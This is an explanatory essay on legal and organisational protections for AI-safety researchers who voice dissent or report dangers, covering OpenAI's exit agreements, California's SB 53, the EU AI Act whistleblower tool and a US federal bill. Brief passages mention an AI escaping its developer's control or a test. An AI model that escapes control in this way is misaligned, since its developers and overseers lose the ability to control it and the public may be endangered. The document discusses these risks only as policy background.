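Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, every group of papers scored zero for full reporting and for structured accounts of uncertainty. Both samples are tiny, and a second person scored only three of the eight papers. Navaie acknowledges that the code is still a proposal and that nobody has shown it has benefits.

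Parts of Navaie's proposal would help a junior researcher. A fellow who fails to reproduce a famous result could point out that the rules required her to report the failure. A mentor who wanted to withhold her result as too dangerous to publish would need an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert to agree. All of them would sign a public record of the decision, and anyone could challenge it before a committee with at least half its members replaced. Navaie also wants funders to spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims, which would create paid work for sceptics.

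But the code regulates research claims, and much of the pressure on juniors concerns opinions that never appear in a paper. It would hardly affect a risk estimate that Hanna gives over lunch. The list of principles includes the use of devil's advocates, but the scoring rules replace that principle with one about how decision makers should use the research, so a paper could get full marks without anyone having argued against it. The extra paperwork would also be hardest on people with little money or computing power, so Navaie suggests grants and computing credits to compensate.

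Disclosure can even put at risk the person it is meant to help. Readers who learn who funded Hanna's mentor can allow for a possible bias, but Hanna still depends on the mentor. The code's channel for reporting errors is public, so if she finds a mistake in the mentor's paper, she may have to point it out under her own name. None of the eight principles covers retaliation or what the mentor may then write in her reference.

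## What company rules and the law protect

Laws against retaliation mostly protect people who report a danger or a breach of the law, and seldom protect people who voice an unpopular opinion. Suppose Omar, the OpenAI employee who deals with outside evaluators, tells California's attorney general that his company has hidden a serious accident. If the company fires him for it, he can sue. If he instead tells his manager that AGI is thirty years away and the team's research agenda is useless, and she replaces him with someone more enthusiastic, he usually has no case.

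Most private employees in the US work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activity. This rule might help an employee who campaigns for an AI bill, but probably not one who makes an unwelcome forecast.

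One reason for drawing the line here is that a research organisation has to judge its staff's reasoning, and their forecasts are partly evidence of it. A court could find out whether a company hid an accident, but it would struggle to tell whether a mentor rejected Hanna's 10% forecast because it was unpopular or because she argued for it badly.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

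Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company for life. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

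A non-disparagement agreement restricts more than a confidentiality agreement, which only stops a former employee from revealing secrets. It can stop her from calling the company reckless even if she relies entirely on newspaper reports. Under OpenAI's terms, a former employee could therefore lose money for expressing a critical opinion.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

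- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let current and former staff raise concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

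Lawmakers have since taken up parts of this. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) connects the state's new protections to concerns raised by staff at the same two companies. Chuck Grassley's office makes a similar case for a federal bill in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, arguing that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from going to the government. Neither measure protects someone who takes a concern to a newspaper, and neither bans non-disparagement agreements outright.

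### What California protects

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. Anthropic supported the bill and several technology industry groups opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law applies only to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to qualify.

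The strongest protection is for "covered employees". AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. But a court could extend the definition to everyone in information security or limit it to the few people who work on catastrophic risks.

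SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports either a breach of its safety rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The employee is still protected if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it.

The definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

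Suppose Omar had predicted the break-in at Hugging Face and expected it to cause $50 million in damage. That is too little to count as catastrophic, but the law could still protect him if he reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, since SB 53 makes that illegal for large developers. LawAI points out that New York, by contrast, protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person.

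Employees outside the covered group can also report breaches of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. They could tell the authorities that their company misled the public about catastrophic risk or failed to report a serious incident within the required 15 days. This option may help more people than the provisions on catastrophic risk do, because an employee can more easily check whether the company missed a deadline than estimate how many people an AI might kill.

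If a company retaliates, a covered employee can sue, recover legal fees and ask a judge for an early order against the retaliation. The judge must then consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. To win, the employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation, while the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. If a court finds it 60% likely that Omar's report contributed to his dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have fired him anyway for mishandling a file, Omar wins because 60% meets his standard of proof but not the company's.

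These rules matter because employers and employees often disagree about why someone lost their job. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. California's rules on proof would help her only if her concerns qualified, and a product's danger to children usually wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk.

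The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but a junior employee has to be willing to bring one. Congress could also weaken the protections, because federal law can override SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal to suspend state AI laws for three years. Its effect on SB 53's whistleblower provisions would depend on the final wording.

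### Europe and the unfinished federal bill

The EU has a separate channel for reporting breaches of its AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people professionally connected to certain AI providers report anonymously to the AI Office, which oversees the most general AI models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says these people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

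The European Commission's whistleblower channel for the AI Act opened in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For the first eight months, people who used the channel had to rely mainly on anonymity.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states apply through their own laws, protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including volunteers, unpaid trainees and job applicants. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI regrets that SB 53 has no similar protection for relatives, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

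The directive also forbids forms of retaliation that are unusually relevant to juniors, including negative references, ostracism and blacklisting. But its protection applies only if someone has reported a suspected breach of EU law, so Hanna couldn't use it against a mentor who gave her a poor reference for saying 10%.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would protect more kinds of warning than SB 53. Current and former employees and contractors could report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Anyone who won a case would get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could take these rights away.

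Under the federal bill, workers could take such reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, their managers, or colleagues with authority to act. Neither that list nor California's includes independent evaluators, though the federal bill might cover reports to an evaluator the company has hired to investigate. So an employee who tells METR about a danger may not be protected, even if METR understands the problem better than any official.

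Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and it went to a committee. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither the original bill nor the amendment had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. If Congress passes neither before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

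### Four people who see the same problem

Suppose four people learn that an AI company is hiding a serious accident. Omar works for the company, and Mia is an intern there. Ravi is paid by a non-profit through a fellowship, but his mentor works at the company. Hanna is still a student and hears about the accident from a friend. The table shows what protection each would have after telling the right authority, assuming they worked where the law applied and the company was large enough to be covered.

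| Who reports | California | EU | US federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, a salaried safety researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mia, a paid intern | Yes for lawbreaking; for catastrophic risk, only if her job involves such risks | Yes, and she would have it even if unpaid | Yes |
| Ravi, a fellow paid by a non-profit | None against the mentor's company; some against the non-profit if he is legally its employee | Probably, if he learned of it through his work | Only against the non-profit, if his stipend counts as pay for work |
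| Hanna, a student who needs a reference | No | No, unless she learned of it through work or a job application | No |

Ravi's position is the most awkward. He may see the company's unpublished results every day, but the company doesn't employ him and can end the collaboration without dismissing anyone. His mentor can also decline to recommend him. A fellowship could fix some of this by contract. For example, it could require partner companies to promise not to retaliate against fellows who report a danger, and guarantee the rest of the stipend if a placement ends after a report.

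Hanna would be hard to protect even if the law covered her. A mentor can write her a reference of two polite sentences instead of an enthusiastic page, or take three weeks to answer her email. Neither is clearly a punishment, and the reference contains nothing false. Hanna may never see it.

If they had only disagreed with the company about timelines, and had not found a hidden accident, every cell in the table would be "no", with perhaps a few exceptions for political activity.

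### What clear company rules could do

A company can go further than SB 53, which already requires large developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. It must also tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report.

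But an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, while a retaliation claim requires reasonable cause for the belief. LawAI warns that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. A company could close this gap by promising to protect everyone who reports in good faith.

Omar also needs to know whom he may talk to outside the company. A useful rule might let him send METR a test result once he has removed details of the model's design and a manager has approved it in writing. If the manager hadn't answered within two days, a named deputy would have to decide. Omar could then work with METR without guessing what he may share, and if the company later accused him of misconduct, it could show which step he had skipped.

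The October 2026 dismissals show how much can depend on unwritten rules. According to Korbak and colleagues, Balesni's understanding was that senior staff supported his work with other companies, but that is hard to prove once there is a dispute.

Omar should also be able to reach the board without going through the executives he is worried about. An evaluator working inside the company could let him raise a concern without sending a document outside. According to the dismissed researchers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. But SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation, and one who fears losing access may soften a report as a junior employee would.

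Companies have good reasons for secrecy. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the company's safeguards. A detailed account of how an AI escaped from a test could help someone repeat the escape before engineers fix the flaw. Executives and evaluators also need to write to each other frankly. OpenAI said in a public statement quoted by Chan that it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust". SB 53 allows for these concerns by keeping employees' reports out of public records and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on.

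These reasons justify strict rules about documents, but rarely restrictions on opinions. Omar can say he puts the risk at 30%, or that the company is moving too fast, without revealing anything secret. A company could promise in writing that staff may publicly state their own views on timelines, risk and research priorities, as long as they use public information and don't claim to speak for the company. That would protect speech that whistleblower laws don't cover. A non-profit could make the same promise to its fellows.

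Even good rules can't make managers want to hear bad news. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that organisations can carry out safety procedures for their own sake without reducing risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, people on several teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger. A hotline could have carried their warnings further, but someone with authority would still have had to delay the launch. The article recommends rewarding "curmudgeons", people who habitually criticise, which is a much bigger change than letting them complain.

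Rules also protect only people who know about and trust them. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) counts this requirement among the law's strengths. From January 2027, California's attorney general must also publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports. A low number of reports could mean that companies have few serious problems or that employees are afraid to report them. Companies could make the figures more useful by publishing how many internal reports led to a change and how many of the employees who made internal reports under their own names still worked there a year later.
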